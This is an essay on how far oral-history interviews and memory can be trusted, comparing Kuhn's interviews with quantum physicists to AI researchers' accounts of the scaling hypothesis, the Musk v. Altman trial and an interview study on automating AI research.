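By 1961 many of the physicists who had created quantum theory were dead or dying, and little was known about how they had done it. Two American learned societies started a project to interview the survivors and copy their papers for future historians. They chose Thomas Kuhn to lead it, a historian with a doctorate in physics who would soon be famous for his theory of scientific revolutions. By 1964 Kuhn and his colleagues had done more than 200 interviews with 100 people, including Niels Bohr, Werner Heisenberg and Paul Dirac.

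Like most listeners to AI podcasts, Kuhn wanted to know where the ideas came from. *Why would you expect me to remember that?* (Potters, 2026) describes how badly this went. In 1962 Kuhn complained to the project's funder that "we so very seldom get useful answers" to historical questions of technical substance. A year later he wrote that almost nobody could say much about the sources of new ideas, the difficulties of developing them or how other physicists had received them. Kuhn knew how inaccurate scientific biographies were, so he had expected scientists to get the story wrong, but he was surprised that so many said they couldn't remember and wondered why anyone thought they would.

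Bohr did give a wrong account of how he developed his 1913 model of the atom. The model combined Ernest Rutherford's picture of electrons around a tiny nucleus with the new idea that energy comes in fixed amounts. Its great success was to explain the Balmer formula, a numerical rule for the colours of light that hydrogen gives off. Kuhn or his colleague John Heilbron guessed from hints in Bohr's letters and the published paper that Bohr had worked out a detailed quantum version of Rutherford's atom some time before he saw that the formula was relevant. They asked him about this repeatedly, but Bohr found the questions "silly" and insisted that he could have done no significant work on atomic models without the formula.

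Bohr couldn't conceive of having done some work that documents found later proved was his. Heilbron and Kuhn, in a 1969 article that Potters quotes, called such tricks of memory typical of the people they had interviewed. They wrote that other scientists also couldn't conceive of having done work that later developments had removed from "the corpus of proper physics".

Bohr's error was the opposite of ordinary hindsight bias. He forgot a real step towards the answer because, once he had the answer, that step no longer looked like physics. An AI researcher might similarly forget a year spent on a method the field has since abandoned, even if they later used something they learned from it. Bohr's account was coherent, so nobody would notice such a gap just by listening to the interview.

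AI researchers may recall events more accurately than Kuhn's physicists, most of whom were in their seventies or eighties and were looking back more than forty years. Bohr was 77 and weak, and he died the day after his last session (Good 2017, *Gathering the human stories of science*). Kuhn also didn't publish anything like an error rate in these reports, so his complaints are the impressions of a frustrated but unusually well-informed interviewer.

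### Why they remembered the institutes better than the ideas

The same physicists who had trouble recalling where a concept came from could describe the institutes and the people in them. Kuhn and his colleagues called this "a living and often a moving picture" of the world in which the physicists had worked. The interviewers hadn't expected such descriptions and, Potters writes, often failed to follow them up.

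Neisser's study of Dean suggests one reason for the difference. A physicist who went to the same institute every day for years could draw on hundreds of similar days to remember how it worked, but may have had a particular idea only once. The physicist then taught and used the finished theory for decades, rehearsing the later version in each lecture.

But the interviewees' memories of institutions may have been less accurate than they seemed. Kuhn and Heilbron knew the papers and letters well enough to catch mistakes about physics, but they had no comparable records of who was friendly with whom in Copenhagen and weren't looking for mistakes about that. A vivid account that nobody checks is likely to seem more accurate than a hesitant one that somebody does, and in the 11 September surveys people's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

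Even so, an interviewer probably has a better chance of learning how an AI lab usually divided its computing power than of learning when one of its researchers first believed in scaling.

### Chief executives and the value of "I don't remember"

Many people who speak for the AI industry run companies, and they need to recall only the last few years. Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, asked chief executives to describe their firms' current strategies, and two years later asked them what those strategies had been. In 58% of cases the second account disagreed with the first, which Golden had validated. The errors appeared systematic. Golden thought the executives had either forgotten or were trying to present their past behaviour in a good light, and it is hard for an outsider to tell which.

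Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997) re-examined the study in *Retrospective reports in organizational research* and thought the situation "not so dire". They argued that recollections are usable if the questions measure something reliably and validly. If executives have to choose between two vague descriptions of their strategy, for example, and one in five picks the wrong one even at the time, then a fifth of the later answers would be wrong even if nobody had forgotten anything. A specific question such as "Did the firm close a factory that year?" should therefore get more accurate answers than a vague one such as "Was the firm innovative?"

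This objection is fair, but it gives only limited reason to trust interviews about AI, because questions such as "Did you believe in scaling at the time?" are much more like the second one.

Accuracy also depends on whether people can decline to answer. Koriat and Goldsmith (1994) distinguish how much a person remembers from how much of what they report is correct, and argue that psychologists had confused the two partly by ignoring whether people were free to hold back. Suppose a company founder remembers the answers to six questions out of ten and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others. If the founder has to answer all ten, about seven answers will be right, or 70%. If the founder can say "I don't remember", they will give only six answers, but all will be right.

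The replies that frustrated Kuhn may therefore have been a good sign. Podcast guests have less encouragement to give such replies, and an editor may well cut any they give. The option to stay silent can't remove every error, because people who are sure of a mistaken memory, as Bohr was, won't use it.

Under good conditions, free recall can be very accurate. Diamond, Armson and Levine (2020), in *The Truth Is Out There*, tested people's memories of a mask-fitting session at a hospital and an audio-guided art tour. Between two days and two years later, people described these events in their own words, and 93% to 95% of the details the researchers could check were correct. However, they recalled at most about 25% of the experience, according to the Association for Psychological Science. *Regaining Consensus on the Reliability of Memory* argues more broadly that psychologists have been too pessimistic,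 and that memory is malleable but essentially reliable.

The conditions of the experiment may explain why its results differ from the cases of Dean and Bohr and the 58% figure. Diamond points out in *How accurate is our memory?* that the participants had heard no misinformation, had no very similar events to confuse with the real one, and faced no leading questions. A prominent AI researcher has read other people's histories of the field, has sat through hundreds of similar meetings, and may be talking to a host with a theory of their own. What people are asked to remember also matters, because later events can change the meaning of an early experiment but not the route of an art tour.

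### What oral historians say in their defence

Oral historians have long known that memory is unreliable, but they have good reasons to interview people anyway, most obviously that some things were never written down. In 1914 James Franck and Gustav Hertz published an experiment that physicists later came to regard as the first confirmation of Bohr's atom. Their paper doesn't mention Bohr, so a historian can't tell from it alone whether they had dismissed his theory or never heard of it. Franck told Kuhn that he hadn't heard of it when they wrote the paper and first read Bohr in 1916, as a soldier in hospital.

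Franck's answer is more believable than most because it makes him look less far-sighted, and because he added that he wasn't sure whether he had heard of Bohr's idea in the two years between. Kuhn kept asking about Bohr and never asked how Franck, a partly paralysed soldier, had got hold of a physics paper during the war, which only Franck could have told him.

Documents also have gaps. A presentation at the 2014 annual conference of the European Group for Organizational Studies (EGOS) cautioned that people choose what to record, and that meeting minutes may list the main points but leave out the discussion that gave them their meaning. The speakers recommended supplementing archives with interviews and memoirs. They also repeated historians' complaint that someone who hasn't been through the archives will too easily take an interviewee at face value. At an AI company, the code history will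 show when an engineer tripled the size of a model, but perhaps not that two colleagues had spent a month arguing against it.

Mistaken recollections can also be informative. Alessandro Portelli interviewed people in the Italian steel town of Terni about Luigi Trastulli, a young worker whom police had killed in 1949 during a protest against NATO. Many of them wrongly placed his death in 1953, during the street fighting that followed mass layoffs at the steelworks. Portelli saw that they had moved the death to the struggle that meant the most to them, so he could use the error as evidence of what mattered to people in Terni. Bohr's denial can similarly be read as evidence of how completely the 1913 model had changed his sense of what counted as work on the atom.

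*What oral historians and historians of science can learn from each other* (2019) contrasts how the two fields use interviews. Oral historians have grown more interested in "composure", or how people construct a life story they are comfortable with. Historians of science tend to read written autobiographies critically but treat interviews as a source of facts. The article, which draws on British Library interviews with scientists, suggests that each group should borrow from the other. That seems right, but neither use of interviews can replace the other. For example, a sensitive reading of a researcher's life story won't establish whether, in 2018, the researcher expected scaling to work.

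### Preparing, pressing and showing the documents

Good, who directed the history centre at the American Institute of Physics, allows at least 30 hours to prepare for an interview by reading the scientist's CV, any autobiographical writing and a good selection of their research papers. The week or two that Dwarkesh Patel spends reading before a podcast compares well with this. Preparation allows an interviewer to ask precise questions and to notice when an answer doesn't fit. It led Kuhn and Heilbron to suspect that Bohr had forgotten something, although it didn't help him remember it.

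Pressing people for precision is riskier. When Senator Howard Baker demanded Nixon's exact words, Dean at first said he couldn't recall them. When Baker kept asking, Dean attributed a compliment to Nixon and called it "close to the exact language". A few minutes later he insisted that he himself had used the word "contained", which appears nowhere in the transcript. Neisser suspected that the tough questioning had, if anything, made Dean seem more credible.

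After the interview, the institute lets scientists review the transcript. They can correct a name or polish a sentence, but they can also remove a passage that is too critical of a colleague, or close it to readers for some years. This makes the transcript more accurate on small points but somewhat less candid.

The historian Lillian Hoddeson wrote a chapter about clashes between recollections and written records, *The conflict of memories and documents* (Hoddeson, 2006). The most direct way to deal with these clashes is to bring the documents to the interview. An old letter or notebook can establish a date, remind someone of a forgotten project, or prompt them to explain why their account differs from what they wrote at the time.

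The 11 September surveys contain a rough test of how well such reminders work. People described their personal memories and also answered factual questions, including where President Bush had been during the attacks. Shortly before the 2004 survey, Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11* showed Bush in a classroom as he heard the news. Among people who saw the film, correct answers rose from 59% in 2002 to 90% in 2004, and were still at 87% seven years later. Among those who didn't see it, the figure rose from 62% to 80%, probably because the scene was widely discussed. The film couldn't remind people where they themselves had been, and their errors about that mostly persisted.

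A document can correct someone's memory of a fact it contains, and the correction can last for years. But the people who in 2011 correctly recalled where Bush had been may have been remembering the film. Likewise, a researcher who agrees with an old email after reading it has not confirmed what it says, which is another reason to ask what the researcher remembers before showing them the email.

Documents help less with events they don't record. Dean, who had no diary, prepared his testimony by going through newspaper clippings and working out what he had been doing at the time of each one. The method was sensible, but he still placed the discussion of Nixon's million dollars in the wrong meeting, because no newspaper had reported what the two men said in private.

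The papers that contradicted Bohr turned up too late for Kuhn's team to show him. Anyone interviewing AI researchers today will probably have the same problem, because the emails and planning documents that could correct a memory usually belong to the company, and outsiders tend to see them only when a court case makes them public, as one did with OpenAI's.

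## How researchers remember the rise of scaling, and what documents show

Few internal emails about the rise of scaling are public, but AI researchers published papers, gave recorded talks and wrote essays about it at the time. Anyone can compare these with what the same people say now. Interviewees usually say that a few people saw early that models would keep improving as they got larger, while almost everyone else missed it.

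Sometimes the interviewer supplies this account. Patel opened his 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* by calling Amodei "one of the very few people who has seen scaling coming for years". Few guests would dispute such a compliment. Old papers can show whether larger models were improving steadily, but it is harder to establish whether a particular person expected this to continue, and how many others did too.

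### Speech recognition at Baidu

Amodei joined the Chinese search company Baidu in late 2014 to work on speech recognition under Andrew Ng. He told Patel that he was new to the field and tried the simplest things. He added layers to the network, trained it for longer, gave it more data, and "saw these very consistent patterns". He told the podcaster Lex Fridman much the same story in 2024 (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), but added, "I didn't measure things precisely in those days."

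In December 2015 his team at Baidu published a paper on its system, Deep Speech 2. The team had trained the same model on different amounts of English speech and counted the words it got wrong.

| Hours of training speech | Words wrong, ordinary recordings |
|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2% |
| 1,200 | 13.8% |
| 12,000 | 8.5% |

By the paper's rule of thumb, ten times as much data cuts the error by about 40%. The second step in the table fits this rule, but the first step cut the error by 53%. Larger models also made fewer mistakes. The paper therefore confirms Amodei's memory of the pattern.

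"Deep Speech 2" doesn't show what Amodei himself thought of the scaling pattern. He is listed first only because the names are in alphabetical order, and others favored scale too. Around 2015 Ng was comparing AI to a rocket, with a large neural network as the engine and data as the fuel. Amodei's recollection is easier to believe because he doesn't claim to have foreseen much at Baidu. He told Patel that he hadn't known the pattern was unusual and had assumed it might apply only to speech.

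Others had noticed similar patterns before him. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft trained programs to choose between easily confused words and found that they were still improving at a billion words of training text. In December 2017, after Amodei had left Baidu, Joel Hestness and colleagues there published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They found that error fell along a smooth curve as data grew in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech. The error fell much faster in some tasks than in others. Ten times the data roughly halved it in speech recognition but cut it by only about 15% for models that predicted the next word, though the two errors measure different things.

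Amodei told Fridman that the paper "that first showed it" came out in early 2020, "where we first showed it for language". He was referring to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Jared Kaplan, Amodei and eight colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University. He may have meant only that language came first among his own team's papers. If he meant the whole field, the 2017 Hestness paper contradicts him, and Kaplan and colleagues called that paper perhaps the closest to theirs. They went much further, with larger models and a law for computing power, so it is understandable that people remember their paper better.

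### When Amodei became convinced

Amodei has given several dates for when he became convinced about scaling. He gave the investment firm a16z a later date than he gave Patel or Fridman. When Patel interviewed him again in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei*, Amodei gave both an early date and a late one.

| Interview | What Amodei was describing | Date he gave |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, 2023 | How he formed his view of scaling | Gradually, from 2014 to 2017 |
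| Fridman, 2024 | When he "really got conviction" | Between 2014 and 2017 |
| a16z | What gave him confidence that scaling laws would hold | 2019, with GPT-2 |
| Patel, 2026 | When he already held his present hypothesis | 2017 |
| Patel, 2026 | When he "first saw the scaling" | 2019, and "50/50" |

Some of these accounts are compatible. He could have suspected something in 2015, written it down in 2017 and become more confident in 2019, and the 50% may refer to a much bolder claim about where scaling would lead. But he can't have first seen scaling in 2019 if he saw it at Baidu. A biographer who had only one of these interviews could date the start of his belief in scaling to almost any point in a five-year period.

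A memo that Amodei says he wrote in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", could narrow this down. He told Patel that it argued that clever new methods matter little compared with a few ingredients: computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, and a training goal that keeps working at any scale. He thinks there were also two points about keeping the calculations numerically stable.

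He recalled that GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model, "had just come out" when he wrote the memo. OpenAI published the model in June 2018, so either the memo is from 2018 or he was thinking of results he had seen inside the company. The second is plausible, because he told Fridman he first saw those results in 2017. He also told Patel that "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's essay arguing that general methods using more computing power work best in the end, appeared "a couple years later". Sutton posted it in March 2019, which fits a memo from 2017 better than one from the summer of 2018.

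OpenAI doesn't seem to have released the memo, so its date and wording can't be checked for now. In 2026 Amodei illustrated the memo's point about training goals with rewards for solving maths and coding problems. Those examples may have been in the original, or he may have chosen them because AI companies work on such problems now.

Amodei's view was on the public record by May 2018. In *AI and Compute*, an analysis for OpenAI, he and Danny Hernandez estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, a more than 300,000-fold increase. That estimate measures computing power, not model performance, but they also wrote that in many areas more computing power seemed to lead predictably to better performance. This confirms Amodei's claim that he believed in scaling before GPT-2, but only partly confirms his claim that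 he believed in it by 2017.

One of Amodei's best-supported memories is of a mistake. He told Patel in 2023 that he "was not prescient" about how far scaling alone would go. He said that in 2020 he had wondered whether adding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, would be more efficient than continuing to make models bigger. The paper that introduced GPT-3 in May 2020, which lists him as last author, confirms this recollection. It says that scaling up pure text prediction would probably run into limits, and it suggests reinforcement learning among the remedies. His 2026 statement that he has held "the same hypothesis" since 2017 therefore seems a little oversimplified, though the memo may have allowed for reinforcement learning from the start.

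### Sutskever's slogan and Branwen's surprise

Amodei remembers meeting Sutskever shortly before OpenAI was founded in 2015. He says one of the first things Sutskever told him was "The models, they just want to learn." Nobody else has a record of the conversation, so the quote can't be checked.

There is better evidence for the belief behind them. In December 2014 Sutskever gave a talk on machine translation at NIPS, the main neural-network conference. On his concluding slide, he wrote that if you have a large dataset and train a very big neural network on it, success is guaranteed. He showed the slide again at the same conference ten years later. The slide confirms that he held this belief in 2014, at least about tasks like translation, where researchers had millions of examples of right answers. It doesn't show whether he also expected then that a model trained to predict text would one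 day write software.

Branwen, who has a reputation as an early believer in scaling, wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020 that GPT-3 had kept improving with size "to the surprise of most (including myself)". He understood the result faster than most people, but he hadn't been sure of it beforehand. He revises his pages, so he could have added the admission later, but people seldom go back to an old essay to admit they were surprised.

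After describing what he saw in 2017, Amodei told Fridman that a few people came to similar views about scaling "around the same time", and named Sutskever, Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" and Branwen's essay. But Sutskever had expressed such a view in 2014, Sutton's essay is from 2019 and Branwen's is from 2020. These dates contradict Amodei's account, although Sutton may well have held his view for years before he wrote it down.

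### What a scaling law could predict in 2020

The 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues is the record that people usually have in mind when they say that scaling was predictable. Its authors trained many language models of different sizes and measured each one's loss, which is a measure of how badly it predicts text. Text reaches a model in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token the model gives a probability to every possible next one, and the loss is the average of −log(probability given to the token that actually came next). When data and training time were not the limit, the loss followed

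loss = (constant / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters. Doubling N therefore cut the loss by about 5%. The paper had similar formulas for data and computing power, and the pattern for computing power held over more than a millionfold range.

A loss of 3.0 (using natural logarithms) means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 5%. With the paper's exponent for computing power, ten times as much computing would reduce the loss to 2.67 and raise the typical probability to about 7%. Researchers could forecast this improvement before building the larger model, but they couldn't tell from the forecast whether that model would be able to do addition.

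The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got only about half of two-digit additions right and almost no three-digit ones. The full 175-billion-parameter version got nearly all of the two-digit additions right and about 80% of the three-digit ones. The loss curve did not indicate that such a jump was coming.

Part of the explanation is that a correct answer often requires several correct tokens in a row. Suppose an answer has five digits, and a model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is 50%, the whole answer will be right about 3% of the time. At 80% it will be right 33% of the time, and at 95%, 77%. Steady progress on single digits therefore looks sudden to someone who marks only complete answers. Even so, the scaling law doesn't include the necessary information about how accuracy on each digit depends on the overall loss.

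Amodei made the same distinction in 2023, when he told Patel that the loss was sometimes predictable to several significant figures but that specific abilities were as hard to predict as the weather on a given day. He had seen cases in which the probability of a right answer climbed from one in a million to one in a thousand long before the model got it right. A researcher who says "I knew the models would keep improving" may therefore mean that the loss would keep falling, and there was strong evidence for that by 2020. If they mean that models would learn to program, they were relying on judgement or luck.

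The early scaling laws also contained an error. Kaplan and colleagues advised anyone with ten times the computing power to make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should each grow about threefold. The people who had been right about scaling had spent two years building models that were too large for their data, which doesn't fit well with accounts that they foresaw how scaling would develop.

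### What language researchers thought their colleagues believed

Interviewees often say that hardly anyone agreed with them at the time. A 2022 survey suggests that researchers were bad at judging even their peers' current opinions. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, by Julian Michael and colleagues, surveyed 480 people who worked on natural language processing (NLP, the study of getting computers to handle human language) about their views on disputed questions and how they thought everyone else would answer.

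One question was whether existing techniques, scaled up with the data and computing power that could become available this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Only 17% agreed. On average, respondents had guessed that 47% would.

In mid-2022, two years after GPT-3, strong believers in scaling were a minority, but their colleagues thought they made up nearly half the field. Enthusiasts could have felt outnumbered even though sceptics felt surrounded by them. A sceptic who now recalls that "everyone had gone mad for scaling" may be accurately remembering a mistaken belief they held in 2022.

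The survey doesn't refute Amodei's impression that few people agreed with him in 2017, because opinion had five years to change. It also asked about a strong version of the belief in scaling. Someone could expect larger models to keep improving for decades and still doubt that this would solve nearly everything, so the share who believed in a weaker version was probably well above 17%. The respondents also chose to take part and may not have been typical. Still, the survey recorded beliefs and guesses on the same form before anyone knew how things would turn out, which no interview about 2017 can do.

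### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Sutskever and others. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaking a commitment to run it as a charity. At the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, witnesses testified under oath about the company's early years, and lawyers showed the jury the witnesses' old emails and Brockman's private journal.

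Brockman's memory of the need for computing power matches the record. The local news site Piedmont Exedra reported his testimony that in 2017 OpenAI's founders were looking for hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars to pay for it. They also considered merging with the chip company Cerebras, whose planned chips he called "the compute we thought we were going to need". Glitchwire's *What OpenAI Saw in Cerebras* quotes a 2017 email in which he wrote that exclusive access to the company's hardware would give OpenAI "an overwhelming hardware advantage over Google".

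This account helps OpenAI because it makes forming a for-profit company look technically necessary. But Brockman wrote the email seven years before the lawsuit, so he can't have written it to persuade the jury. The email confirms that he already thought computing power could be decisive. He could have wanted more of it than Google had, though, without expecting language models to improve with size.

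Sutskever's testimony was more colourful but less useful. When the judge asked how more computing had helped OpenAI, he compared it to "the difference between an ant and a cat", according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* (2026). He added, "If there's no funding, there is no big computer." That statement also supported OpenAI's case, and he had a financial interest in the company. Reuters' *Former OpenAI executive Sutskever discloses nearly $7 billion stake in AI firm* (2026) reported that he told the court his stake was worth about $7 billion. But he had helped remove Altman as chief executive in 2023, so he wasn't simply an ally.

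Brockman's journal was Musk's most damaging exhibit. In one entry from 2017 he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He testified that a billion dollars would have made all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile, Local News Matters reported. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pointed out that Brockman's stake was now worth close to $30 billion and asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion. Brockman conceded that he had not. The entry proves that he was thinking about money in 2017, but not that money decided what he did, as Musk needed the jury to believe.

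Fortune (2026) reported that in November 2017, after Brockman and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, Brockman wrote in another entry that Musk could "correctly" tell people "we weren't honest with him in the end". At the trial, Brockman denied ever promising Musk that there would be no for-profit subsidiary.

The longer quotation in Local News Matters makes this look less like a plain contradiction. In it, Brockman first writes that he "can't see us turning this into a for-profit without a very nasty fight". He seems to have been imagining what Musk could say if they went ahead, rather than confessing to something they had done. But he did write "correctly", and the longer quotation doesn't account for that word.

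The journal has limits as a record, even though Brockman wrote it at the time. The entries for one six-week period in 2017 run to roughly a hundred typed pages. He described it as a "stream of thought" in which he tried to "puzzle things out", and said that it contained contradictory statements, so a lawyer can probably find a line to support either side. Fortune dates the line about a billion dollars to September, while Local News Matters dates it to August. A journal like this is very good evidence of what crossed someone's mind. To find out what he had decided, a historian would need to read all of it and see which thoughts he kept returning to.

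Musk's memory mattered most on the question of when he learned of the alleged breach. Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*, reported his testimony that by late 2022 he was worried that Altman was trying to "steal the charity". Musk's claims would fail if he had known about the alleged breach more than three years before he sued, so a late date helped him and OpenAI needed an earlier one.

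OpenAI's lawyers had an email from March 2019 in which Altman described the new for-profit arm to Musk, who also received a summary of its terms. According to Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight*, Musk answered that he had read only the headline, not "the fine print". The email can't show how much he read. Piedmont Exedra reported that OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, also suggested that Musk's testimony about a 2018 term sheet differed from what he had said earlier under oath. Musk testified that he stopped paying OpenAI's rent in 2020 because he no longer trusted Altman. He could still have felt betrayed only in 2022, but his earlier distrust makes that date seem rather late.

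On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, and Musk's lawyer announced an appeal, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury never decided whether Altman and Brockman had broken a commitment, so the verdict is not evidence that they remember 2017 accurately.

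The documents didn't settle everything that the jury left open, either. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026), a reporter who had followed two weeks of testimony couldn't point to a single conclusive document. The judge had said the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe".

### The beliefs that failed

Brockman also testified that Musk had failed to see the potential of the early technology behind ChatGPT. "You needed to dream a little bit," he said, according to a Wired report that Askhoma reproduced as *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me*. The report also quotes an email from early 2018 in which Musk said OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure". California Insider's *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial* (2026) reports that Musk left the board that February and texted an adviser that he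 would try to move three or four OpenAI people to his car company, Tesla.

Musk may have been right that OpenAI needed far more money but wrong about whether it could raise it. In another email from December 2018, which OpenAI published in 2024, he wrote that the company had no chance of mattering beside Google without a dramatic change in its resources, and that it needed billions of dollars a year. Microsoft invested its first billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019.

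The public knows about Musk's prediction because he is famous and went to court. Most failed predictions are much harder to find. In 2017 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, had high hopes for "capsule networks", a new design for recognising objects that never displaced the standard ones. OpenAI ran a robotics team for years but had disbanded it by 2021. A researcher who was certain in 2015 that robots were the route to AGI may have been just as thoughtful as Amodei, and would have an equally interesting story, but podcast hosts have less reason to invite them.

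This is survivorship bias, a form of selection bias in which only the successes remain to be observed. Suppose ten guests say they were confident about scaling in 2015, and old emails confirm all ten accounts. If twenty researchers made comparably bold bets on the future of AI that year, half succeeded, which would suggest real insight. If two hundred did, only 5% succeeded, which could easily be luck. The ten interviews would sound the same in either case. Interviewing more guests like those in *The Scaling Era* wouldn't help, because it wouldn't show how many people were confident about something else.

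The same problem arises within a single career. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that he had been right about some things but "wrong about most things", and that being right about 10% is enough to put someone well ahead of many people. If he was right about 10%, then for each correct early belief an interviewer asks him about, there may be nine wrong ones that nobody brings up.

Kuhn's physicists often couldn't say where their ideas had come from. Amodei similarly couldn't explain to Patel why he had generalised from speech recognition when others hadn't. "I genuinely don't know," he said. He said he had been obsessed with that direction and that "it may just have been random".

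## Interview studies of AI researchers: who is asked and how

Someone who wants to describe what a field thinks needs a rule for choosing people to interview, unlike a podcast host, who can invite whoever makes for a good conversation. They should also report how many people declined. A few groups have interviewed AI researchers in this more systematic way, mostly about whether AI will soon be able to do AI research.

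### Twenty-five researchers on AI that builds AI

If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, they could help build better systems, which would do that work even better. An "intelligence explosion" is a version of this loop that speeds up with each round and eventually needs no people. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews about this possibility with 25 of the 182 people invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each.

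Field and colleagues used Google Scholar to find seven of their 25 participants, who had written papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement. Eight came from workshops at two big machine-learning conferences. The other ten were professional contacts or people recommended by earlier participants (snowball sampling). Seven participants worked at a leading AI company and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked for nonprofits. Field and colleagues call all 25 leading researchers, which seems an overstatement, since five were PhD students.

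Patel's guests each used their own definition of AGI. Field and colleagues avoided this by defining each key term for participants when it first came up. But they deliberately defined automated AI research broadly, to cover any AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most advanced models, which coding assistants arguably already did in 2025. One company researcher complained that people talk as if automation were "not happening today". Another participant might have heard the same definition and pictured the complete replacement of human researchers.

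The paper identifies participants only by number and role, though an appendix gives one student's university. Participants could skip questions and review their quotations before publication. Anonymity probably made some of them more candid. One said that in academia "you can't talk about this" for fear of losing funding.

To count opinions in the interviews, the first author labeled passages by theme, which social scientists call coding. No one else coded the passages, so the labels could not be compared with a second coder's. For the paper's charts, the team gave Anthropic's model Claude one transcript at a time and asked it to sort the participant into one of a few positions, with an option for unclear cases. British researchers with thousands of written survey answers tried automated methods but chose to code by hand because it captured more of the range of answers, according to RAI UK's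 *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Field and colleagues had only about twenty hours of conversation, so they could have asked a second person to code all of it.

| What participants said | Participants or transcripts, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research is among the most severe and urgent AI risks | 20 |
| It would amplify other AI risks | 18 |
| AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it | 17 |
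| AI will progress from helping with code to doing research on its own | 17 |
| Technical limits are a reason to doubt explosive growth | 16 |
| Having research ideas is a different ability from carrying them out | 15 |
| Automation would concentrate power | 6 |

The first and fifth rows overlap. Of the 25 participants, at least 11 must have both called automation a severe risk and expressed doubts about explosive growth. Citing "20 of 25" as the number who expect an intelligence explosion is therefore a misreading.

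The questions also affected the counts. The interviewers asked whether automation might be "significantly amplifying other risks", and 18 transcripts contain the idea that it would. They did not ask about power concentration, so the six people who raised it did so unprompted. That makes the count more impressive than it looks, and the other 19 people may well have agreed with them.

Some figures in the abstract don't match those in the body of the paper. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve their most capable research models for internal use. In the body, half of the 20 people who answered the question clearly expected this. The first author and Claude may have sorted some answers differently. Outsiders won't be able to check, because the team promised participants that it would delete the transcripts when the research was complete.

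### What "20 of 25" supports

Suppose first that Field and colleagues had drawn their 25 participants at random from a large population. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of population shares that fit the result:

range = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share in the sample (0.8), n is the number of people (25), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The range is 61% to 91%. In repeated random samples, ranges calculated this way would contain the true share about 95% of the time.

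But 157 of the 182 people invited didn't take part. The share of all those invited who held the majority's view could be anywhere from 11% (20 of 182), if none of the 157 held it, to 97% (177 of 182), if all of them did. Narrowing this range requires some assumption about the people who didn't take part.

People who worry about a subject are probably keener to discuss it. In a comment under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano supposed that worried researchers were three times as likely to answer a survey. A reported 40% could then really be about 20%. The same assumption would reduce the 80% in Field and colleagues' interviews to 57%, which is still a majority but a much less striking one.

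Snowball sampling makes the 61% to 91% interval too narrow even if nobody declined. The formula assumes that answers are independent, but people tend to recommend people they talk to, and participants reported that colleagues in similar institutions thought alike. If the ten network recruits formed two circles of five, and answers within each circle had a correlation of 0.5, the variance from those ten people would be 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large as from ten independent people. The 25 interviews would then be equivalent to 25² / (15 + 3 × 10), or about 14 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 54% to 93%.

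These circles are hypothetical, and the true effect may be smaller. Field and colleagues sensibly asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. But some of the first contacts came through a training programme for AI safety researchers, who probably worry about AI more than average. Widening the interval doesn't correct for any bias this introduced.

The firmest conclusion is that concern about the risk is not limited to people selling AI or to people outside the companies. Only five participants are missing from the 20, so the 20 must include at least four of the nine academics and at least two of the seven company researchers. Field and colleagues make no claim about a consensus among AI researchers.

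### Companies and universities

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics were more likely to see major obstacles. All the company researchers said the subject was regularly discussed at work. One PhD student said that academics who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some participants didn't fit this pattern, including a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. Participants' explanations for the split included first-hand experience of rapid progress, commercial incentives, and believers leaving universities for the companies.

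The groups are too small to measure the split precisely. If six of the seven company researchers and four of the nine academics had called the path clear, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about one time in seven. The participants' descriptions of their workplaces are better evidence than the dots on the paper's charts that the two cultures differ.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reported survey results from Anthropic in which 91% of the company's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The survey can't establish which group is right, but a journalist who interviewed only Anthropic employees could easily assume that most people shared their view.

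### What a handful of interviews is good for

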